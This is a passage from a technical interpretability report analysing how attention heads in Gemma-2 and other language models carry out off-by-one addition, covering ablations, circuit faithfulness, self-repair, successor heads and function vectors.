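It seems unlikely that zeros flipped the answer by disrupting the model in some general way, because a badly disrupted model would not get every sum right. The final normalisation cannot by itself have turned a 7 into a 6. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that ablating a head often shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales up whatever is left. For one head in a small model, this happened on every token they examined under zero ablation. But scaling all the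 logits by the same positive factor does not change their order.

Zero ablation doesn't show how much the matched figures overstate the heads' effect, because both methods give accuracies of 0% and 100%, and accuracy at those limits can't reflect the difference. Subtracting the lead of 6 over 7 under one method from the lead under the other would measure the overstatement, since (L + q) − L = q.

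### Why the readings all survive

Removing the heads should bring back the ordinary sum whether they had been supplying a push towards 7, an instruction to add one, or something cruder such as "not 6".

More ablations of this kind, on more prompts, would not help decide between the three readings. The readings disagree about the vector the heads write, and setting the heads to zero deletes that vector. The experiment then measures L, which is a property of the rest of the model.

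The 100% rules out one strong version of the computation reading, in which the heads work out both 3 + 3 and the extra 1, and the rest of the model has no usable 6. Only zero ablation can show this, because a matched output could have supplied the 6 itself. The heads must be changing an existing answer. This agrees with the logit lens curves, where the ordinary sum has built up before the late layers start to shift towards 7.

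### The circuit on its own

Ye and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the 18 heads of their circuit (six FI, eight PT and four consolidation heads) and knocking out the other 654. The circuit recovered 78.4% of the raised examples' effect, a measure called faithfulness. But F, the lead of 6 over 7, was still positive at 0.56, so the circuit alone leaves the true sum slightly ahead.

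In the full model, the raised examples lower F by 8.43, from 7.17 to −1.26. A set of heads therefore has to recover more than 7.17 / 8.43, or about 85%, of this drop before 7 overtakes 6 on average.

To find what was missing, the team tried adding each of the other heads to the circuit in turn. Six raised faithfulness by more than 1.5 percentage points each, and one, H36.6, lowered it by 3.44 points. The approximate values of F below follow from the percentages that the team reports:

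| Heads left running | Recovered | F |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit of 18 heads | 78.4% | 0.56 |
| Circuit plus the six helpful heads | 89% | about −0.3 |
| Circuit plus all seven | 82% | about 0.3 |
| Full model | 100% | −1.26 |

The six extra heads are thus just enough to make the circuit prefer 7, and adding H36.6 as well tips it back to 6.

The effects of these heads are not additive. The individual contributions of the six helpful heads sum to 13.2 points, but together the heads contribute only about 10.6. H36.6 subtracts 3.44 points when added to the original circuit and about 7 when added after the other six.

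*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) explains why this happens. The measured effect of replacing one component includes its interactions with the state of the rest of the model. Replacing several components adds interactions among them, which no single-head measurement can detect. In GPT-2 small's name task, ablating all 144 heads lowered the lead of the correct name by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. The path-patching scores that selected the FI heads came from changing one head at a time, so they are a rough guide to what the group does.

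H36.6 is also odd because its attention pattern matches that of the FI heads, yet including it weakens the off-by-one answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, reports a similar split in three Pythia models. Some heads that appeared to carry the task supported the correct answer, while others suppressed it, and removing the suppressors raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The same head could suppress the correct answer in one task and support it in another. A head can therefore attend to the example answers and still weaken the answer that follows their rule.

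Two of the six helpful heads fit none of the three roles. At the "=" signs, H40.0 attends to its own position when the examples are correct but not when they are raised. The team suspects this weakens the ordinary answer. H37.4 attends from each "=" to earlier ones, perhaps picking up the outcomes of those examples.

Ye and colleagues checked two more criteria, taken from Wang and colleagues' (2023) work on the name task. A circuit is complete if it and the full model respond alike when both lose the same heads. The team removed subsets of heads, some random and some chosen by a search, and compared F in the circuit and the full model. The two values rose together, but F was mostly a little lower in the full model. Something outside the circuit therefore still supports 7 after the listed heads are removed, and the team calls the circuit "partially complete". When the subset was all the FI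 heads or all the PT heads, both the circuit and the full model returned to ordinary sums.

A circuit is minimal if every head in it contributes. For each head, the team chose by hand a set of other heads whose removal would expose that head's effect, and it found an effect above 2% every time. Each head therefore matters with at least one set of other heads removed, though perhaps not in the intact model.

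The exact scores depend on how the team ablated the heads. Miller and colleagues tested several published circuits and found that small changes in the ablation method often changed faithfulness greatly. If the heads outside the circuit push the output towards 6 in ordinary addition, as the FI heads do, matched replacement would make the circuit look worse than it is.

Even if the circuit were perfectly faithful, we wouldn't know what its heads write. The circuit includes only attention heads, and if they write an instruction to add, MLP layers outside the circuit may do the adding.

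### The same heads in other tasks

Ye and colleagues then replaced the six FI heads in four other tasks, again with matched outputs from an ordinary version of each:

- In off-by-two addition, the example answers are two too high.
- In shifted multiple choice, the answers to exam questions move one letter along, so that B becomes C. The questions come from six subjects in which Gemma-2 normally scores about 90%.
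- In the Caesar cipher, each letter becomes the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet (c → e for a shift of two).
- In base-8 addition, the model has to add two-digit numbers written with the digits 0 to 7.

In all four, accuracy on the altered task dropped substantially, and the model often returned to its ordinary answers at close to the normal rate. But the six heads did not fully account for performance on letters. In the main examples, accuracy was still 12% on shifted multiple choice and 36% on the cipher. When the team also replaced the three weaker heads, H32.4, H28.6 and H24.9, accuracy fell to nearly 0% on shifted multiple choice and 0% on the cipher.

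Gemma-2 could not do every version of these tasks. It did reasonably well on the cipher only for shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. Replacing the FI heads consistently worsened its performance on the tasks it could do.

The letter tasks count against the narrowest correlate reading, that the heads only raise larger digits, because such a signal cannot help turn a B into a C. To help, the signal would have to represent something like "further along" for letters as well as numbers. A "not x" signal would help in every one of these tasks, because lowering the usual answer is useful in all of them.

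"Not x" can't be the whole explanation of the cipher, though, because lowering c leaves 25 other letters, and something must favour e among them. The ablation doesn't show that the FI heads do this. Other components might favour e while the heads only stop the model from answering c, in which case removing the heads would still bring c back. H24.9, one of the three weaker heads, could be suppressing c, since on addition problems it lowers x whatever the offset. The team replaced all three weaker heads together, so we can't tell which mattered.

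The reuse fits the instruction reading well, since "move along by two" applies equally to 6 and to c. It is also compatible with the computation reading, but the heads would then need to produce successors of letters as well as digits. The reuse therefore makes a general signal somewhat more likely, but it does not show whether that signal means "move along by k" or "not the usual answer". The evidence for reuse comes only from matched replacement, because Ye and colleagues report zero and mean ablations only for off-by-one addition.

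### A shift without its condition

Base-8 addition is the most revealing of the four tasks because its rule has a condition. In the problems used here, whose answers have two digits in both systems, the base-8 answer looks the same as the ordinary one if the units digits add up to less than 8. Otherwise, it looks like the ordinary answer plus 2. For example, 13 + 35 is 48 in ordinary arithmetic and 50 in base 8.

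Ye and colleagues split the second situation in two, according to whether one digit or both must change, and ran 100 prompts of each kind with 32 examples per prompt. The table shows which digits the model changed from the ordinary sum, with the correct behaviour in bold:

| Problem | Ordinary sum | Base-8 answer | Neither digit | Units only | Left digit only | Both digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
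| Case 1, e.g. 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | **93** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2, e.g. 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 68 | 0 | 16 | **16** |
| Case 3, e.g. 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 83 | **14** | 0 | 0 |

Most of the errors are failures to shift, but the model also shifted 7 times in Case 1, where it should have left the sum alone. It correctly changed only the units digit in 14 Case 3 prompts, but wrongly did the same in 6 Case 1 prompts. So whether the model shifts depends only loosely on whether it should. The overall accuracy hides this, because even a model that can't add in base 8 gets every Case 1 problem right.

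Replacing the FI heads made the model leave both digits unchanged on all 300 prompts. This removed both correct and incorrect shifts, and accuracy in Case 1 rose from 93% to 100%. The heads are therefore necessary for the shift, whether or not the rule calls for it. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can learn a simple "+2" from the examples to some extent but struggles to learn when to apply it.

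The condition may be hard for these heads in particular because the ordinary sum doesn't determine whether to shift. Both 20 + 21 and 25 + 16 make 41 in base 10, but the base-8 answers are 41 and 43. A head with only the ordinary sum could not distinguish the two cases, and neither could a later layer with only that sum and an instruction to add 2. Either the head or the layer would need the original digits or a record of the carry. This follows from the arithmetic and is not a finding about Gemma-2.

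Case 2 should be easier, because the ordinary sum ends in 8 or 9, which can't occur in base 8. The model changed at least one digit of that sum more often there, in 32 prompts compared with 14 in Case 3. But in half of the 32 it changed only the left digit and kept the impossible 8 or 9, so it was hardly checking for valid digits.

### When other components compensate

Ablation can also understate a head's contribution. In GPT-2 small's name task, three heads copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the correct name's lead, normally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the separate effects of all these heads.

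Gong and colleagues show that a perfectly dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant head while the model is intact. To find backups, they measured how much each head's effect grew after they removed the three main heads. This ranked the known backups well above other heads. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method no longer found the known backups.

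Off-by-one addition shows no comparable recovery. If Gemma-2 had backups that could supply the +1, it should still have given some x + 1 answers without the six FI heads, but it gave none. Self-repair is therefore not a serious objection to the main result, though it could still distort the size of the effects, including the −27% for H39.7.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to normalisation and some of the rest to small sets of MLP neurons. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had traced 39% of self-repair in the name task to two heads that normally lower the score of the correct name, and lower it less when the main heads are removed.

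Ahmad and colleagues generalise this idea, arguing that what looks like a reaction to damage is mostly opposition that was already there. They tested an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 9B and three other models on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. The team varied the strength of this signal and measured how 81 later components responded. They had selected these components because their output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsity. Of the 81, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 pushed against it. When the signal weakened, their opposition weakened too, which made up for part of the loss.

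This seems to conflict with the idea of dormant backups, though Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out components that switch on only after damage. Apart from a check on GPT-2 small's name task, their evidence comes from one kind of question, so it may not apply to arithmetic.

Gemma-2's consolidation heads plausibly counteract the FI heads. They come after all six FI heads and receive their output. When Ye and colleagues added the consolidation heads' output to short prompts, the combined effect raised x and lowered x + 1, the reverse of what the FI heads do. If the consolidation heads also do this during off-by-one addition, removing the FI heads weakens this opposing effect too, so the measured effect is smaller than the FI heads' own effect.

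A graded ablation could test whether the consolidation heads are counterweights or dormant backups. Ye and colleagues report only all-or-nothing replacements. A graded version would move the FI heads' output in small steps from its value with raised examples to its value with correct ones, and measure at each step how much the consolidation heads add to the logits of 6 and 7. If the heads are counterweights, their contribution should change steadily from the first step. If they are dormant backups, it should stay flat until much of the signal has gone.

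## Attention patterns and weights: copying, incrementing or signalling

Ablation deletes a head's output, so it can't show what the output contained. Attention patterns and weights can narrow this down, because a head produces its output from the positions it attends to, using matrices that anyone can inspect in an open model.

### Where x could come from

Let n be the position of the final "=". A head adds this vector to the residual stream there:

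out = Σ_j a_nj · v_j, where v_j = h_j · W_V · W_O

The vector v_j is what the head would write if it put all its weight on position j. To get the weights a_nj, the model takes the dot product of the query at n with the key at each j, divides by the square root of their dimension, and applies a softmax, as *Focusing on Language* (2025) sets out. The weights are therefore positive and sum to 1.

Information in a transformer only moves forwards through the prompt. The stream at the "3" of "1+1=3" is therefore the same at every layer whether the test question is "3+3=" or "4+1=", and so is v_j for every position in the examples. If a head attends only to the examples, its output is

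out(x) = Σ_(j in examples) a_nj(x) · v_j

and x appears only in the weights. (This derivation and its consequences below follow from the architecture and do not come from Ye and colleagues.) Such a head cannot fetch the sum of the test question and add one to it. It can only take more from some examples and less from others. If its weights are also the same for every question, it writes a fixed vector, which cannot follow x.

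The head's direct effect on the gap between 7 and 6 is a weighted average of the effects each position would have on its own, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For the head to favour 7 over 6 on the running prompt, what it writes from the "3" or the "5" would therefore have to favour 7 by itself. Copying either digit wouldn't do this, but a push towards larger digits would.

The answers in sixteen examples cover many digits, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over them dilutes anything specific to one digit and preserves what the examples share, which is the offset k. Such a head should therefore carry k more easily than x, which favours the instruction reading or a simple push towards larger digits.

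Attention to the test question would remove this constraint. By the late layers, the stream at the final "=" already holds a provisional 6, so a head that gave some weight to its own position could write information about x. A small weight could be enough, because a position's contribution to the head's output also depends on the length of v_j. A weight of 0.05 on a long vector adds as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector a tenth as long.

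Even then, if the weights are fixed and the final "=" holds only x, the head can only add a part that depends on x to a part that depends on k. Changing the offset from 1 to 2 then changes the output by the same vector for every x. A broad peak at x plus a slope can favour x + k, as in the earlier calculation. But if the x part raised only the digit x, no fixed k part could make x + 1 score highest for every x. The k part would have to raise each digit more than the one below it, and 9 would then score higher than 4 when x is 3. To do better, the head would need weights that change with x, or earlier layers would have to combine x and k at the final "=", in which case the head would only pass on their result.

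Ye and colleagues show the attention patterns of selected FI heads as images, in which the final "=" attends to the example answers. They don't report how much attention goes to the test question, or whether the weights change when the question does. If the test question gets no attention and changing it doesn't change the weights, those heads don't compute f(x) = x + 1.

### Reading a head from its weights

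An attention head's query-key circuit consists of its query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, which determine where it attends. Its output-value circuit consists of the matrices W_V and W_O, which determine what it writes. Researchers can study both circuits without running the model on any prompt.

Multiplying a token's vector by W_V · W_O and then by the unembedding W_U gives the output-value circuit's effect on every logit when the head attends fully to that token. For the digits, this gives a ten-by-ten table with a row for each attended digit and a column for each possible answer. A copying head has its highest values on the diagonal, and a suppressing head has its lowest there. An incrementing head has its highest values one column to the right of the diagonal.

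Ferrando and colleagues describe a summary statistic for copying across the whole vocabulary, which is the number of positive real eigenvalues of the table. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits. For the ten digits, perfect copying gives ten eigenvalues of 1, and perfect suppression gives ten of −1. If the head maps each digit to the next and 9 to 0, the ten eigenvalues are evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane, and only one is positive and real.

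Readings from weights can match what a head does on real text. *Copy Suppression* built such a table for one head in GPT-2 small. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. When the head attended strongly to a token in ordinary web text, the same was true in 78.2% of cases. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) used the method to distinguish three heads in the same layer of another model. One mapped objects to their categories and the other two did not, though one of these tended to copy.

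Both of these studies fed in token representations taken after the first MLP layer, a method that assumes the attended position holds little besides its own token. This is doubtful for the FI heads, because by layer 39 the residual stream at the "3" also holds whatever the PT heads have written there, which may be a record of the offset. A table made from plain digits would show only what H39.7 does with the digit, not with that record. A useful test would have to take the residual stream from actual off-by-one prompts.

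The weights could also help explain why some heads oppose each other. In two pairs of PT heads and one pair of consolidation heads, the two heads push in opposite directions. Ye and colleagues suspect that grouped-query attention, in which neighbouring heads share keys and values, helps heads learn to oppose each other. If two heads share W_V and attend to the same positions, their outputs can differ only through W_O, so comparing their W_O matrices would test this.

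### Successor heads

Some attention heads turn a token into the next one in a sequence, and researchers found them from their weights. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested heads on eight groups of tokens: numbers up to 200, number words, words such as "first", days, months, the abbreviations of both, and letters. A head passes the test for "Monday" if its output-value table gives "Tuesday" a higher score than any other day. Its successor score is the share of these tokens for which it passes, and a successor head scores above one half.

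The team found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, but GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia-1.4B, which the team studied most closely, the best head scored eight times as high as the second-best.

To see how this head increments, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on token vectors taken after the first MLP layer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a vector into a few recurring parts, or features. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share a feature. The feature for 2, for example, was active for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "February" and "twelve". When they passed these mod-10 features through the head's output-value matrices, each one raised the scores of numbers whose last digit was one higher.

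A linear probe trained only on numbers written as digits supports this. It correctly predicted the position modulo 10 for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and number words. Editing the features also changed the head's output. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head favour "eighth".

When the new digit was larger than the old one, these edits succeeded in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers 20 to 29. They did much worse when the new digit was smaller, because the head generally boosts values above the correct successor more than values below it. The mod-10 features lack this "greater-than bias", so the head must also use something else. The edits also failed to steer days and letters, even though both are part of the succession test.

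In ordinary text, the same head also completes acronyms and sometimes promotes an item that comes later in a sequence but isn't next. Incrementing accounted for 38.2% of the reduction in prediction error that the team traced to the head. In 64 numbered lists, however, the head did more than any other to promote the correct next number.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports that one head in GPT-2 small has a successor score of 90.6% on number words, compared with an average of 3.0% for all heads. But the same head didn't produce the next month when given a month. A single score across many kinds of sequence can hide this kind of failure.

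Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the heads behind sequence continuation in three models of about one billion active parameters. Xu selected five heads per model by their attention pattern and removed them, then compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers:

| Model | Accuracy lost, selected heads | Accuracy lost, random heads |
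|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 38 points | 21 points |
| OLMo 1B | 81 points | 57.5 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2 points | 21 points |

The random results varied widely, so even the difference in Pythia is uncertain. Xu didn't use Gould and colleagues' weight test to select heads, so the table doesn't refute their finding. It does show that an attention pattern is a poor guide to what a head contributes. Ye and colleagues partly avoided this problem because they selected the FI heads by causal effect before looking at where they attend.

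An FI head may not be an ordinary successor head. If a successor head attended to the answers in the running prompt, it would turn the "3" into a 4 and the "5" into a 6, but the correct answer is 7. To produce 7, it would have to attend to the final "=" and increment the provisional 6 there. But Gould and colleagues found that their successor head reads tokens in the form they have early in the model and writes them in the form that the unembedding reads. The provisional 6 is probably already in the second form, since the logit lens can decode it, so an ordinary successor head might not be able to increment it.

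The offset is a bigger obstacle, because a head's weights don't change from prompt to prompt, so a plain successor head adds one whatever the examples show. The effect of H39.7 changes when the offset is −2, −1 or 2, so the head must be using information about k from the prompt. H32.1 raises digits above x in general, which looks more like the greater-than bias than like incrementing. Running the successor test on all nine FI heads would show whether any has a built-in preference for the next digit.

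### Copying from an example with the same sum

If the examples include "4+2=7", a head could answer "3+3=" by finding an earlier sum of 6 and copying the 7 after it. This is ordinary induction with the sum as the search term, and it doesn't require adding one. The two-step layout would suit this method. A PT head looks back from the 7 to the "=" before it, where the model has computed 6, and could label the 7 with that sum for the FI heads to find.

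The effect of some FI heads changes with k, but this doesn't rule out copying, because what a head copies would also change with the offset. The head would copy x when the examples are correct and x + 2 when their answers are two too high.

Ye and colleagues excluded such copying from their main accuracy measurement. Gemma-2 and Mistral scored higher without the exclusion, when the answer appeared among the examples. Ye and colleagues don't state whether they kept the exclusion for the single-digit prompts used to find and test the FI heads. In the paper's sample prompt, the test answer is 2, which is not among the example answers of 8, 6, 7 and 7.

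This sample is weak evidence. Forty-five ordered pairs of digits have a sum that is still a single digit after adding one. If the team drew every question evenly from these pairs with no exclusion, a test answer of 2 would still be absent from four examples about 83% of the time. Under the same assumption, the test answer would appear among the examples in about 44% of four-example prompts and 87% of sixteen-example prompts. These figures are calculations, not results from the paper. If the exclusion lapsed, Gemma-2 could therefore often have copied the answer from an example.

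Two findings still count against copying as the main explanation. In ordinary induction, a previous-token head influences the induction head's key, which helps determine where that head attends. Ye and colleagues instead identified the PT heads by patching the FI heads' values, which determine what information an FI head takes from the positions it attends to. Extra information in the values would add little if the head merely copied a visible 7. In Llama-3, they also used numbers up to 999 to find FI heads, and in that range four examples would rarely contain the test answer by chance.

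### Two loopholes in the exclusion

Even a strict exclusion would not rule out every form of copying. Consider a head that attends to examples with sums close to x and copies their answers in a blurred way, raising the neighbouring digits too. The question is "3+3=" and the examples include "3+2=6" and "4+3=8". Suppose that copying an answer raises that digit by 3 and its neighbours by 2:

| Digit | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
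|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying "6" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying "8" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Equal mixture | 1 | 1.5 | **2** | 1.5 | 1 |

The mixture peaks at 7, although neither example contains 7 and no component has done any addition. The mixture would even satisfy the definition of the computation reading, because the output depends on x and favours x + k.

Blurred copying needs example answers on both sides of the predicted answer. In the running prompt, the example answers are 3 and 5, so blending them can't give a peak at 7. It also can't explain why Llama-3 continues "1+1=3, 2+2=" with 5, since there is only one answer to copy. A direct test for Gemma-2 would use prompts in which every example has a smaller sum than the question. If the FI heads relied on blurred copying, their push towards x + 1 should largely disappear on these prompts.

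The exclusion could also create a correlate. If it applied to the single-digit prompts, x + 1 was the only possible answer that could never appear among the examples. A head that lowered every answer it attended to, like the suppressing head in GPT-2 small, would not lower x + 1 and so would favour it on average. It would likewise favour x when the examples were correct, and x + 2 when they were off by two.

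Suppression seems unlikely to be the main mechanism. Gemma-2 does better when the answer appears in the examples, the opposite of what suppression would cause. With numbers up to 999, almost every candidate answer is missing from the examples, so suppressing the few that appear would hardly help Llama-3 pick out x + 1. But some individual heads in Gemma-2 could still work this way. To check, researchers could keep the examples fixed and vary the question, so that only some of the test answers appear in the examples.

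### False induction heads

The known heads most similar to the FI heads are copying heads. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied language models that had to classify text after seeing examples with consistently wrong labels. In one toy task, vegetables are labelled "sport", and the model has to label "beet". The model's provisional answers were about equally accurate with correct and wrong examples up to a certain layer, after which accuracy with the wrong examples fell. Gemma-2 shows a similar divergence on off-by-one addition.

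The team suspected late heads that look back at the wrong labels and repeat them, which they called false induction heads. Such a head should attend to labels, prefer labels that follow items of the same class as the new item, and raise the labels it attends to. A prefix-matching score measures the first two properties:

score = (attention to labels after same-class items) − (attention to labels after other items) / (number of labels − 1)

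Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J. Averaged over 14 datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples. Zeroing random heads made little difference. On the toy task, the five heads each raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with −0.04 for random heads.

Ye and colleagues, whose work builds partly on these findings, describe both tasks as two steps, z = f(g(x)). In the labelling task, g classifies the item and f swaps the labels. In off-by-one addition, g adds the numbers and f adds one. The heads may still do different things in the two tasks. To label "beet", the model can find "tomato: sport" and copy its label, because every class has examples. In addition, the model has no answer to copy if none of the examples have the same sum.

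Copying can also favor all the answers in the examples instead of one. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports an experiment with five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex". With no single label to copy, the tested models still put 42–67% of their probability on the labels in the examples, as if they had retrieved the whole set. In off-by-one addition, raising the probability of every example answer would lower that of the correct answer when it isn't among them. If Gemma-2 does something similar, the FI heads would have to counteract this effect.

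Halawi and colleagues' score would be easy to adapt to the FI heads by replacing "same class" with "same true sum". The prompts would need some examples that do share the test question's sum. A high score would suggest copying, and a score near zero would mean that the FI heads don't single out matching examples.

### Missing measurements on the FI heads

Ye and colleagues left the query-key and output-value circuits of these heads to future work. Their code and data are public, and all their experiments ran on one 48 GB graphics card, so most research groups should be able to study these circuits. Three measurements would be especially useful: how the attention weights change with the question, the direct effect on the digit logits of what the head takes from each example answer, and the direct effect of what it takes from the final "=".

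The predictions in the table are deduced from the three readings and haven't been published. "Larger digits" and "not x" are again the two simple correlates.

| Measurement | Computation | Instruction | Correlate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, with the examples fixed and the question varied | Some weight on the test question, or weights on the examples that shift with x | Nearly all weight on the examples, and steady | Larger digits: nearly all on the examples, and steady. "Not x": some weight on the test question, or weights that shift with x |
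| Direct effect of each example answer | If x enters only through the weights, different answers favour different digits | Similar for all examples with the same k, with no digit needing to stand out | Larger digits: rises from 0 to 9. "Not x": if x enters only through the weights, lowers particular digits |
| Direct effect of the final "=" | If x enters here, a peak at x + k, perhaps only after adding the examples' part | Little | Larger digits: little. "Not x": a dip at x |

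The attention weights alone could exclude the computation reading for a given head, but they couldn't confirm it. A head may attend to the test question for reasons that have nothing to do with the +1, or its weights may shift with x without changing what it writes. A more exact test splits up the change in a head's output when the question changes from x₁ to x₂ and the examples stay the same:

out(x₂) − out(x₁) = Σ_(j in examples) [a_nj(x₂) − a_nj(x₁)] · v_j + [test-question part at x₂ − test-question part at x₁]

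The sum over the examples is everything that x contributes by redirecting attention among them, and the rest is what it contributes through the test question. Positions such as the marker that starts the prompt are counted with the examples because they also come before the question. If both terms are close to zero for every pair of questions, the head writes nearly the same vector whatever x is, so it could carry the offset or a general push towards larger digits, but not x + 1. If either term is large, multiplying it by W_U would show whether the change moves the peak from x₁ + k to x₂ + k or only lowers a different digit.

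## Adding the heads' output to a different prompt

Nobody has published output-value tables for the FI heads, so the closest look at what they write comes from adding their output to a different prompt. Ye and colleagues recorded the heads' output on off-by-one prompts, added it to short prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which contain no sums and no offset, and measured how the logits of the ten digits changed. If the output amounts to +1, the model should shift from 3 towards 4. The method comes from research on function vectors, where a positive result has a fairly specific meaning that doesn't fully carry over to heads near the top of the network.

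### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact description of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They extracted and tested it in three steps:

1. Find the heads. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task, then give one head its average output from intact prompts. The more this raises the probability of the correct answer, the more the head matters.
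2. Average each chosen head's output over many prompts for the same task, and add up the averages. The sum is the function vector.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream on a new prompt, and count how often the model now performs the task.

For example, adding a vector averaged over prompts that pair countries with their capitals makes the model name a country's capital in unrelated text. Those prompts contain many different countries, so the vector can't hold the answer for any particular one. Todd and colleagues therefore describe function vectors as triggering a procedure in the model, not as performing the task, and this report classes them as instructions.

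Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently reported the same phenomenon in 2023, with other models and tasks, and called the result a task vector. They took the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, rather than selecting heads, and used it to overwrite the stream on a prompt without examples.

A simpler vector that only made the names of all capitals more likely could pass the same test. On a prompt about France, the model already assigns higher probability to words related to France, so "Paris" might come out on top. Todd and colleagues checked this by decoding their vectors with the unembedding, and the highest-scoring words were often plausible answers. But other vectors they built to favour the same words worked less well than the originals. Function vectors therefore contain something beyond a list of likely outputs. In some cases they can also be combined, for instance into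 a vector for "the capital of the last country in the list".

It is less clear how reliably the method works. In 2025, researchers tested function vectors, task vectors and a third steering method on up to 36 models, far more than the original studies had used. The results varied widely, and many models showed no improvement. Other work suggests that written instructions and examples of the same task engage only partly overlapping mechanisms, so a model may not have a single vector for each task. If adding the heads' output to a different prompt has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the heads carry no instruction, and a success in one model may not extend to others.

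### Why FI heads are not the usual function vector heads

Ye and colleagues say that FI heads fit the general description of heads that transport a task, but distinguish them from the function vector heads found earlier. One reason is that naming a capital takes one step, while off-by-one addition has a second step that depends on the result of the first.

The other reason is where the heads are. For Llama-2, the team compared its own FI heads with the ten function vector heads that had the strongest effects in Todd and colleagues' results. The function vector heads are in layers 9 to 16, and the FI heads are in layers 29 to 31. Llama-2 is a poor model for this comparison because it can barely do off-by-one addition. But the gap is large, and in Llama-3 the three heads that Hu and colleagues found to carry k in their add-k task are also in layers well below the FI heads.

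This difference in depth affects what an insertion can show. A vector added in layer 10 of 32 can start a long procedure in the layers above it, while one added in layer 39 of Gemma-2 has only two full layers and one MLP layer left. If adding the vector that late makes the model output x + 1, either those few layers can carry out the instruction or the vector already contained much of the answer.

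The two kinds of head could still be related. Yin and Steinhardt found evidence that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training and change later. Ye and colleagues suggest checking whether FI heads develop the same way.

### The digit grids

For each digit x from 0 to 9, Ye and colleagues built the prompt "x−1 = x−1, x =" and recorded the ten digit logits before and after adding a head's output at the final "=". The changes in the logits form a ten-by-ten grid with a row for each x and a column for each possible answer. A head that adds one should produce a bright diagonal one column to the right of the main diagonal.

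The rows for x = 0 and x = 9 are awkward. The x = 0 prompt starts with "−1=−1", and the correct answer for x = 9 is 10, which isn't a single digit, so the row has no cell for it. The grids also record logits, so they don't show how often the model would answer 4 instead of 3.

The paper describes some heads in words. In their conference slides, Ye and colleagues give short captions for the grids but don't name the heads. The table below matches the captions to the heads in the order the paper lists them, because this order agrees with the effects the paper describes. This matching is an inference, and the entries marked "probably" depend on it.

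| Head | Change with k = 1 | Other offsets | Reading it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| H39.7 | Raises x + 1; probably also raises x − 1 and lowers x | Changes with k | Computation or instruction |
| H39.12 | Probably raises x + 1 and x + 2 | Changes with k | Computation or instruction |
| H36.7 | Probably lowers x | Not described | Correlate ("not x") |
| H32.1 | Raises digits above x | Still lowers x | Correlate (larger digits, "not x") |
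| H32.6 | Unclear; probably lowers digits below x | Not described | Correlate (larger digits) |
| H25.13 | Lowers x; probably also x − 1 | Changes with k, strongest at ±2 | Computation or instruction |
| H32.4 | Probably lowers x − 1 | Not described | Correlate |
| H28.6 | Lowers x − 1; probably also x | Not described | Correlate |
| H24.9 | Lowers x | Still lowers x | Correlate ("not x") |

The last three heads fell short of the path-patching threshold, but the team included them because their grids showed notable patterns. H32.6 and H25.13 passed the threshold, but their effects in the grids are so faint that the team also provides rescaled versions. The two methods can disagree because path patching to the logits measures only a head's direct effect, while adding a head's output in layer 24 or 28 also affects the logits through all the later layers.

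When the team added the outputs of all nine heads, the combined grid showed the +1 function. The captions give a rough idea of how such imprecise outputs can add up to a precise function. The next table counts the captions that mention each digit as raised or lowered. Because it ignores how strong the effects are, it is only an illustration.

| Digit | x − 2 | x − 1 | x | x + 1 | x + 2 | x + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
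| Captions that raise it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Captions that lower it | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | −1 | −3 | −5 | **+3** | +2 | +1 |

The count peaks at x + 1, although no caption describes a head that raises x + 1 alone. The heads mostly lower x and x − 1. x + 1 leads x + 2 only because one caption describes a head that raises both x − 1 and x + 1. If that head is H39.7, which had by far the strongest published effect in path patching, it provides most of the precision, and the other heads mainly suppress the old answer.

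### What follows the offset

The team repeated the insertion with head outputs from prompts with offsets of −2, −1 and 2. The grids for H39.7, H39.12 and H25.13 changed with the offset. This rules out a fixed "next digit" signal for these three heads, but it doesn't distinguish between the computation and instruction readings, since both require the effect to vary with k.

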